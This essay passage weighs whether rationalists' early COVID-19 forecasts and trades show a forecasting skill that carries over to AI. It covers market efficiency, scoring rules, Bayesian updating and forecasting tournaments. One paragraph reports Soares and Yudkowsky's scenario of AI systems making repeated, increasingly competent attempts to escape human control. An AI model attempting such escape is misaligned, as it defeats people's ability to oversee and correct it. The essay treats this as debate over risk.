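Dai took his success as the "final nail in the coffin" of the efficient market hypothesis, the claim that nobody can reliably beat the market because prices already reflect available information. Yudkowsky, who had long believed in the hypothesis, publicised the trade and began to wonder whether markets price certain unusual events badly.

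The economist Scott Sumner, writing on Econlib in April 2020, agreed that rationalists seemed to have been ahead of most people. This made him less confident in the efficient market hypothesis, but "only a little bit". On 5 February he had noticed that share prices didn't seem to reflect the pandemic that some experts expected, and he had kept his shares. He thought investors' optimism had been defensible. SARS had not had a dramatic impact outside China, China was getting the new outbreak under control, and the US had only 15 known cases on 20 February. Investors might have expected richer countries that had watched China to do at least as well.

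Sumner also traced Yudkowsky's tweet of 17 February about an obvious looming pandemic to an article quoting an anonymous American in China. The American was right that a pandemic was coming, but also thought that only a miracle could stop the disease, and the epidemic in China soon came under control. An investor reading the article in February would have had no easy way to tell which claim to believe. Sumner saw this as the main difficulty. Some well-informed people will always disagree with the market, and he could not see how this episode would help anyone know when they are right.

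One of his readers, Matthias Görgens, replied that the problem for the hypothesis was that some people had done better than the market using public information, not that the market had failed to predict the pandemic. He preferred a version of the hypothesis in which professionals have already traded on any news by the time an amateur reads it, but successful trades by amateurs challenge even that version.

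Görgens is right that the information was public, but the record share prices of mid-February do not show that investors ignored it. The S&P 500 eventually fell by about a third from its peak. A 10% chance of such a fall should lower prices by only about 3%, and good news elsewhere could easily offset that.

*The EMH Aten't Dead*, a LessWrong essay responding to Dai and others, argued that a single good trade can't refute the efficient-market hypothesis, which allows people to win by luck or through an advantage that others lack. It said that great wealth would be persuasive, as would a complete record of someone's returns, including losing trades, against a benchmark with similar risk. Another member objected in a comment that nobody has to choose between always trusting the market and always trading against it. This member reported seeing a major opportunity about every five years and being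 right each time, but missing the one in 2020. That is a sensible way to invest if the member's memory is accurate, but it makes the dispute very hard to settle, because a person would get only about eight such opportunities in a working life.

Critics also complained about what people did not report. *Zoom Technologies, Inc. vs. the Efficient Markets Hypothesis* faults Yudkowsky for not publicising Dai's later losses. Dai replied that nobody had been misled, because his final gain was larger than the sevenfold gain Yudkowsky had reported. The paper makes a stronger criticism of people who said in late March that the market would obviously fall much further. It rose instead, and anyone who followed their advice lost heavily, but none of these forecasters seems to have gone back to say so. Yudkowsky himself did well at this stage. According to Sumner, he invested on 23 March, when the market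 hit bottom.

### Mowshowitz in March 2020

Zvi Mowshowitz, a former professional trader and sports gambler, became one of LessWrong's best-known writers on the pandemic, but he did not predict it early. His series of posts begins on 2 March 2020 with a simple post that cites Falkovich's essay. The next, on 13 March, is about school closures and contains no forecast. On 17 March he regretted not having sold everything and bet on a fall, explaining that he "didn't expect it to be this bad".

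By December he remembered the start of the pandemic differently, writing that he had failed to buy put options "even though it was obvious". This looks like hindsight bias, the tendency to overestimate how predictable an event was after it has happened. His account from March is a better guide to what he had expected. An admirer recalled that he had left New York before others did, which may be true but would be a private precaution rather than a dated forecast.

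His reputation rests on what he wrote later. Around the start of June 2020 he summarised his views at length, and much of the practical advice has held up. He thought that surfaces and food were mostly harmless, that an activity was perhaps five to ten times riskier indoors than outdoors, and that even cloth masks helped. He was less reliable on the course of the epidemic. He suspected that in most places it would stop growing once about 25% of people had been infected, and he asked where the spike was in reopened states such as Georgia and Texas, which both had large surges that summer.

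### Alexander's twenty questions

Dai's readers learned of his bet when he was already winning. Mowshowitz often published numerical forecasts before anyone knew the outcome, so readers can see his misses as well as his successes. In April 2020 Scott Alexander gave probabilities for twenty questions, most of them about the pandemic. Mowshowitz and a LessWrong user called Bucky answered the same questions. Alexander scored all three sets of answers in February 2021, in Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*.

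He used a logarithmic rule, adjusted so that an answer of 50% scores zero. Each answer scores ln(2*q*), where *q* is the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. Twenty perfect answers would score about 14. A 90% forecast scores 0.59 if it is right and −1.61 if it is wrong, so one such miss cancels nearly three successes.

Mowshowitz came first, Alexander second and Bucky third. Alexander and Bucky both scored below zero, so they would have done better by answering 50% to every question. Mowshowitz finished "just barely positive", and only after a late change to the rules. All three had given at least an 80% chance that the presidential election would be called within a day, and about a 90% chance that lockdowns would end by November, although Alexander and Bucky thought the lockdown question was ambiguous.

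Mowshowitz also had the advantage of seeing Alexander's answers before giving his own. He could keep the ones he agreed with and improve the rest, while Bucky had to start from scratch. Three of the twenty questions were about the number of American deaths and two were about the same lockdown in the San Francisco Bay Area, so the set provided less evidence than twenty independent questions would have. Alexander admitted that the ranking could be a coincidence, but he doubted it because he knew Mowshowitz's background, and said he would never bet against him on anything.

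Mowshowitz's logarithmic score is the logarithm of the odds by which the outcomes favour him over someone who always says 50%. His score was barely above zero, so the twenty outcomes hardly favoured him over that person. Dai's bet was a harder test because he was betting against the options market, but he took that test only once in public.

### The English variant

In Christmas week 2020, Mowshowitz wrote about a new variant from southern England, later named Alpha, under a headline that included the words "It's Over". Early reports described the variant as about 65% more infectious. He gave a 70% chance that it would cause a huge wave in the US before enough people could be vaccinated, with a likely peak between March and May 2021.

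He assumed that each round of infection took about five days. If restrictions were just strict enough to keep cases of the old strain steady, cases of the new one would grow by 65% every five days, doubling every week. At that rate, one case would become a million after twenty weeks, in mid-May. Immunity and caution would slow the growth, but he expected them to delay it by only a few weeks.

Many others were worried too. Falkovich reported in Putanumonit's *Seeing the New Covid Variant Smoke* (2020) that readers of the post gave a median probability of about 60% to another American wave, and about the same to the variant being at least 50% more infectious. A forecaster with an outstanding record gave an 85% chance that it was more than 30% more transmissible, according to Sempere (2021) in *Forecasting Newsletter*. Alexander's *Coronavirus*, published in Astral Codex Ten early in 2021, put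 the chance of a new wave peaking in March or April at 75%.

One LessWrong member thought this was too pessimistic and submitted about the lowest forecast on the site. On 26 December the member proposed a bet in a Facebook discussion of the variant, but it didn't lead to a bet being made.

The wave did not arrive. Four months after the post, the US was recording 50,000 to 60,000 new cases a day, a quarter or a fifth of the number in the winter wave. In July 2021 Mowshowitz added a correction at the top of the post. He now thought Alpha was about 40% more infectious, not 65%, and he had expected vaccination to go more slowly than it did. At 40%, with his other assumptions unchanged, one case would become about 12,000 in twenty weeks instead of a million.

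Mowshowitz concluded that, given what he knew in December, he should have said 40% to 50%. Few forecasters go back and criticize their own popular posts like this. One miss does not discredit a 70% forecast, but the headline is harder to defend because it presented the outcome as certain.

### Weekly numbers and a public bet

Mowshowitz also predicted the next week's American figures and reported how he had done. *Covid 2/18*, for example, reports that 6.4% of tests were positive the previous week and forecasts 5.7% for the following week. These forecasts are easy to check, but to judge them you need something to compare them with.

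In the week before the Alpha post, he had predicted that 13.1% of 11.5 million tests would be positive and that 2,850 people would die each day. The results were 13.7% of 10.7 million tests and 2,677 deaths. Predicting no change would have been more accurate for both the number of tests and the positive rate, since the previous week had also seen about 10.7 million tests, with 13.8% positive. One week proves little about his skill, and a fair assessment would compare his whole series of forecasts with predictions of no change.

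In early 2022, Mowshowitz also made a bet with Holden Karnofsky, a blogger and philanthropic grantmaker, who gives the terms in *Bet with Zvi about Omicron*. Karnofsky would pay Mowshowitz $40 if at least 75% of US cases between January 2022 and February 2023 came in the first two months. Otherwise Mowshowitz would pay him $60. The bet made sense for Mowshowitz only if he thought he had a better than 60% chance of winning. Official case counts rose by roughly 24 million in the first two months and by about the same number over the next twelve, so he lost on the raw figures.

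## From the pandemic to forecasts about AI

People use COVID-19 to make three arguments about AI. Some trust the forecasters who took the virus seriously early. Others distrust the governments and investors who did not. Still others think AI today resembles the virus in February 2020, when an enormous change was close and most people had not noticed. Only the first argument depends on the rationalists having been right early.

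### Governments and investors that reacted late

In *Open & Welcome Thread*, where he later disclosed his trade, Wei Dai wondered whether a future existential accident would unfold as the coronavirus had. He thought governments would keep responding late because they feared the consequences of overreacting. Every earlier alarm would have been false, and they would wait for clear evidence that came too late.

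Other members gave examples of officials who had suffered for taking action. Critics accused the WHO of being too aggressive about swine flu. In 1976 the US began mass vaccination against a swine flu pandemic that never came, which damaged trust in public health. In 1955 a manufacturer rushed out a polio vaccine, and some batches contained live virus that gave children polio. These cases support Dai's explanation, but the last one also shows that haste can do harm.

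Dai drew a narrower lesson in March, after the US government rescued the economy faster than he had expected. He now thought governments could react quickly to the kinds of crises they had experienced directly, as Asian countries had with SARS and the US had with the 2008 financial crisis. No government has experienced an AI catastrophe, so this lesson is not encouraging about AI.

In early 2021, Nate Soares, who later wrote a book with Yudkowsky about the dangers of superhuman AI, urged effective altruists to get governments to handle biological risks sensibly, as practice for AI. He thought it should be far easier to stop gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous, than to restrain AI, because the pandemic had just killed millions and few people had a financial stake in the research. When the effort achieved almost nothing, he concluded that a comparable warning from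 AI would probably not produce a good response either.

Critics replied that governments had competently handled the Y2K computer bug and the nuclear weapons left behind by the Soviet Union. One reader had found it easy to influence British policy during the pandemic. Another said that campaigners normally expect major legislation to take six to ten years, and that Soares was judging the effort after less than two. A defender answered that controlling AI would be harder than anything governments had managed before. That claim about AI may be true, but the failure to ban one kind of virus research is weak evidence for it.

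Soares and Yudkowsky have since advised people not to wait for an unmistakable warning. In *Will there be warning shots?*, a supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they expect each attempt by an AI to escape human control to be only slightly more competent than the last. People would get used to such attempts, and by the time one succeeded it would be too late.

A similar dispute concerns investors. If they expected AI to transform the economy soon, real interest rates should already be high, because people who expect to be far richer, or dead, have little reason to save. On this argument, the absence of high rates is evidence against transformative AI in the near future. One reply is that markets also missed COVID-19. A participant in the debate believed this until he found a daily timeline of cases, which showed that 21 February 2020 was the first day on which at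 least three countries outside China each confirmed ten or more new cases. Share prices started falling at almost the same time, so investors may have been waiting for proof that the virus was spreading abroad. Another participant doubted that such a sudden crash could be a sensible response to evidence that built up gradually.

On either reading, the market was only weeks late. The S&P 500 peaked 17 days after the New York Times reported that experts expected a pandemic. A delay that short is poor support for the idea that investors could overlook AI for a decade. But if investors wait for confirmed cases, steady prices are weak evidence against any danger that produces no early cases.

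### Matt Shumer's comparison

In *Something big is happening in AI*, Shumer (2026) asks readers to remember February 2020, when anyone stockpiling toilet paper seemed to have spent too long on a strange part of the internet. Shumer, who runs the AI company OthersideAI, thinks AI is now in the "this seems overblown" phase of something much bigger than COVID-19. The essay has reportedly had more than 80 million views, according to Wikipedia's *Something Big Is Happening*.

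His main evidence is his own experience at work. He describes an app in plain English, leaves his computer for four hours, and comes back to find that the AI has written the app, clicked through it and fixed the problems it found. He expects lawyers, accountants and other people who work at screens to have the same experience soon, and reports that the people building these systems say it will happen in one to five years.

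In *Something big is happening in AI, but that’s the only thing*, Chilson and Frazier (2026) agree that AI can complete long, complex tasks at record speed. They object to Shumer opening with a pandemic that killed millions, because it will frighten people into defensive behaviour when AI lets anyone with a smartphone build software. This is mostly a complaint about tone, and it would apply even if Shumer's forecast were correct.

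In *A response to Matt Shumer's AI Essay*, Pavón objects to the forecast itself, arguing that the virus spread regardless of human institutions, whereas AI reaches workplaces through purchasing decisions, regulation and liability rules, all of which take time. Shumer partly agrees, since he expects legal responsibility and regulation to protect some jobs for a while.

The comparison also gets February 2020 wrong. Shumer remembers "a few people" talking about a virus overseas, but more than a third of Americans had told pollsters in January that they were very concerned about it. Coogan, in *AI Is Not Covid*, recalls that everyone in the technology industry knew how quickly a virus could spread. Many things that seem overblown are overblown, so a reader can't learn anything from the resemblance without knowing how many other alarms looked the same at that stage and turned out to be false.

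### Trusting the people who were right

In March 2020, Aaronson argued for trusting the people who had warned about the pandemic. He said he would now rather trust one medical expert whose logic he fully understood than an organisation of a thousand experts exposed to political pressure. His list of people worth listening to included Bill Gates, Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky. A commenter, David Karger, asked how many people with similarly poor reputations had been wrong this time. Aaronson replied that people who had been right when their view was unpopular still deserved more trust, especially if they had been right for the right reasons, and that contrarians who had been wrong deserved less. He suggested multiplying the usual adjustment to trust by about 1,000.

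That multiplication treats a forecast's importance as a measure of its difficulty. Correctly forecasting a pandemic is far more valuable than correctly forecasting a football match, but it doesn't necessarily take more skill.

Aaronson was not writing about AI, though readers can easily extend his advice to it because Yudkowsky is best known for warning about AI. But Hanson is on the same list, and he has argued against Yudkowsky for years about how suddenly AI could become dangerous. Someone who trusts both because of COVID-19 still has to decide which to believe about AI.

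Scott Alexander's account suggests that the people on Aaronson's list may not have made better predictions than the experts, and may just have acted more sensibly on the experts' odds. *A Failure, But Not Of Prediction* illustrates the difference with two characters, Goofus and Gallant. Goofus treats a new idea as false until someone proves it, while Gallant asks how likely it is and weighs the harms and benefits of acting on it. There were few good trials of face masks, so Goofus advises against them. Gallant thinks there is perhaps an 80% chance that they work, and recommends them because wearing a piece of cloth is a minor inconvenience compared with an 80% chance of stopping a deadly pandemic.

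Alexander applies the same test to journalists who said they had only reported what experts believed. He would ask them how confident the experts were. If the experts thought there was a 10% chance of a pandemic that would devastate the world economy, he thinks that should have been the headline.

His account is a conjecture, because he had no record of the probabilities these people held in February. Barnett's 2% estimate fits his account, since Metaculus users gave roughly the same figure. But Dai's trade doesn't fit, because buying put options as a bet makes sense only if you think a crash is more likely than the options' price implies.

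If Alexander is right, the pandemic record is a reason to take precautions at whatever odds the best forecasters give, not a reason to adopt the rationalists' own odds on AI. Someone could accept a sceptic's 1% chance of an AI catastrophe and still want to fund safety research. At those odds, a precaution that would prevent the catastrophe is worthwhile if the loss is more than 100 times its cost. That condition is easy to meet for a research grant and much harder for a worldwide halt to AI development, so the odds matter most for the most expensive proposals. Even following Shumer's advice takes a $20 monthly subscription and an hour of practice a day, or about 180 hours over six months.

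### How much the record should change a reader's mind

Suppose a reader gives a 50% chance that rationalists have a real forecasting edge over other well-informed people. The reader then looks at their pandemic record. If a group with an edge would produce a record this good with probability 0.6, and a group without one would do so with probability 0.3, then Bayes' rule gives

P(edge | record) = (0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.3) ≈ 67%.

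The 0.3 is the hardest of these numbers to estimate. Many groups were discussing the virus, people mainly remember the ones that did well, and hindsight makes their record look better than it was. If these effects raise the probability that a group without an edge would look this good to 0.5, the result is only 55%. A reader persuaded by *Did LessWrong call covid-19 early?* that the forum was not early at all might stay at 50%.

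The effect on an AI forecast is smaller still. Suppose rationalists give some development in AI a 40% chance and other experts give it 10%. A reader who thinks there is a 50% chance that the rationalists have an edge, and weights the two figures accordingly, starts at 25%. Raising the chance of an edge to 67% moves the forecast to 30%, but raising it to 55% moves it only to about 26%. Even these shifts depend on an edge on pandemics carrying over fully to AI.

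### Does forecasting skill carry over?

Denrell and Fang (2010) argue in *Predicting the Next Big Thing* that correctly predicting an extreme event can be a sign of poor judgement. They support this with a mathematical model, two laboratory experiments and data from the Wall Street Journal's survey of economic forecasters. The survey data covered three years of quarterly forecasts of interest rates and inflation, according to Warwick Business School's *Those experts heralded for beating the odds were just lucky*.

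In *“Experts” Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky*, Denrell (2013) told the Harvard Business Review that the analyst who correctly predicted the most extreme outcomes, six, had the worst overall record. This analyst's forecasts missed the actual figures by 41.5% on average, compared with 17.4% for the others. Another forecaster, Sung Won Sohn, correctly predicted high inflation after visiting a company that could not keep up with demand for its $250 jeans. In the two previous periods, he had ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55.

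Fang's explanation, in NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball*, is that extreme outcomes are rare, so people who weigh all the evidence seldom predict them. People who overreact to a few signals predict them often and are sometimes right. Suppose there are 90 careful forecasters and 10 reckless ones. In each quarter, a careful forecaster has a 0.6% chance of making an extreme prediction that comes true, and a reckless one has a 5% chance because reckless forecasters make so many extreme predictions. Someone with one such success is 48% likely to be reckless, though only 10% of the forecasters are. Someone who succeeds two quarters in a row is 89% likely to be reckless.

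The finance blog Daily Speculations objected that the survey data covered only mid-2002 to mid-2005 and that the researchers had used an unfamiliar measure. Three years is a short period, and one very bad analyst proves little. The result also concerns people who regularly make extreme predictions, and Barnett's 2% was not an extreme prediction. A forecaster who gives numbers and records their misses has already dealt with much of the problem.

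A more direct test compares the accuracy of people's short-range forecasts with their views about humanity's long-term survival. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025) examines a tournament of 169 superforecasters and subject experts, held between June and October 2022. They answered 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and other subjects, and 38 had known answers by mid-2025.

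The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found near-zero correlations between participants' accuracy on those 38 questions and their estimates of long-term risk, none of them statistically significant. Neither sceptics nor people who expect disaster can therefore use good short-range scores to support their view. But the test might have missed a modest relationship, because there were few questions and the participants were similar in skill. The most and least accurate groups differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, while a sample of educated members of the public scored 1.82 below the median participant.

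The tournament also included questions about AI progress. Both groups gave low probabilities to what happened, and superforecasters gave the lowest.

| AI outcome | Superforecasters | Subject experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long passages | 20.1% | 43.5% |
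| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts' lead on AI may partly reflect a general tendency to expect fast progress in one's own field. Experts also expected faster progress in climate technology than superforecasters did, but there their forecasts were less accurate. Their median forecast for the 2024 price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 a kilogram, and the superforecasters' was $4.50. The actual price was $7.50.

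### The community's record on AI

The subjects also differ, which is another reason to be careful. People forecasting COVID-19 had daily case counts, established models of how diseases spread, and earlier epidemics for comparison. They found out within weeks whether they were right. Nobody has a set of past AI catastrophes to learn from, and forecasts for 2100 can't be checked for decades. But the community has been forecasting AI itself for more than twenty years, and some of those forecasts can now be checked.

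In *The AI people have been right a lot* (2026), Dylan Matthews describes changing his mind about that record. In 2015, he attended an effective altruism conference and wrote a Vox article criticising the movement's interest in AI. He had assumed that if the danger were real, computer scientists and insurers would be preparing for it. He now thinks he was plainly wrong and trusts the people who expected transformative AI "much, much more".

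As part of his evidence, Matthews says that Ajeya Cotra and Peter Wildeford, two analysts from this community, made very accurate predictions at the end of 2024 about AI in 2025, although they greatly underestimated AI companies' revenue. Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 report *Situational Awareness* also forecast too little, projecting $520 billion of investment in AI infrastructure for 2026. Matthews says the figure is heading for $650 billion to $700 billion, 25% to 35% higher.

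This is much better evidence about AI forecasts than anything from the pandemic, but Matthews does not compare these forecasts with a simple benchmark. The Forecasting Research Institute found that individual participants in its tournament failed to beat an algorithm that just extended current trends. Someone who had extended AI trends in 2024 might also have done well.

Matthews's memories of the conference are less useful. He recalls meeting Chris Olah, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic; Amanda Askell, who shapes the character of Anthropic's model Claude; and Buck Shlegeris, who founded the safety group Redwood Research. But he admits he doesn't remember everyone he met, and people who became prominent are easier to remember. He also works for a funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, which has close ties to this community.

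Some of these people helped make their own expectations come true, which nobody predicting the spread of a virus was trying to do. The blogger henryaj points out in *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI* that many effective altruists who feared AI took important jobs at the companies accelerating it. They may have been right about the technology and still made the danger worse.

The older record includes serious misses. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* grew out of its author's reading of old white papers, blog posts and mailing lists, which lowered his opinion of Yudkowsky's forecasts and, to some extent, the community's. In 1999, when he was about 20, Yudkowsky expected nanotechnology capable of destroying humanity to arrive by 2010. The author later acknowledged that he had not explained how he found his examples, which matters for judging how representative they are.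 Matthews also mentions the Extropians, a futurist movement that flourished in the 1990s, as a case where this kind of speculation went badly wrong. Critics and admirers have both picked their examples by hand, so neither set can be used to calculate a success rate.

A forecast of AI's progress can also be right while a forecast of its dangers is wrong. In the EA Forum discussion of *The AI people have been right a lot*, one reader who had thought AI was a "nothingburger" now believed the safety community had been right about progress, and even too cautious, but regarded the effect of that progress on AI risk as a separate debate. Matthews himself still doubts predictions of 30% annual economic growth, though he no longer dismisses them.

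The community's credibility is now at stake in a much bolder forecast. In April 2025, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario that Scott Alexander helped to write. In it, AI overtakes the best human AI researchers during 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of that year. Progress is so fast in the scenario because AI does more and more of the AI research.

The result will be informative either way, even though a scenario is not a probability. If AI becomes superintelligent before 2028, the outcome will favour someone who said 50% over a sceptic who said 5% by ten to one. If it does not, and nobody has deliberately slowed development, the outcome will favour the sceptic by nearly two to one. The pandemic record, in the illustration above, favours a real edge by only 1.2 to one after accounting for selection and hindsight.
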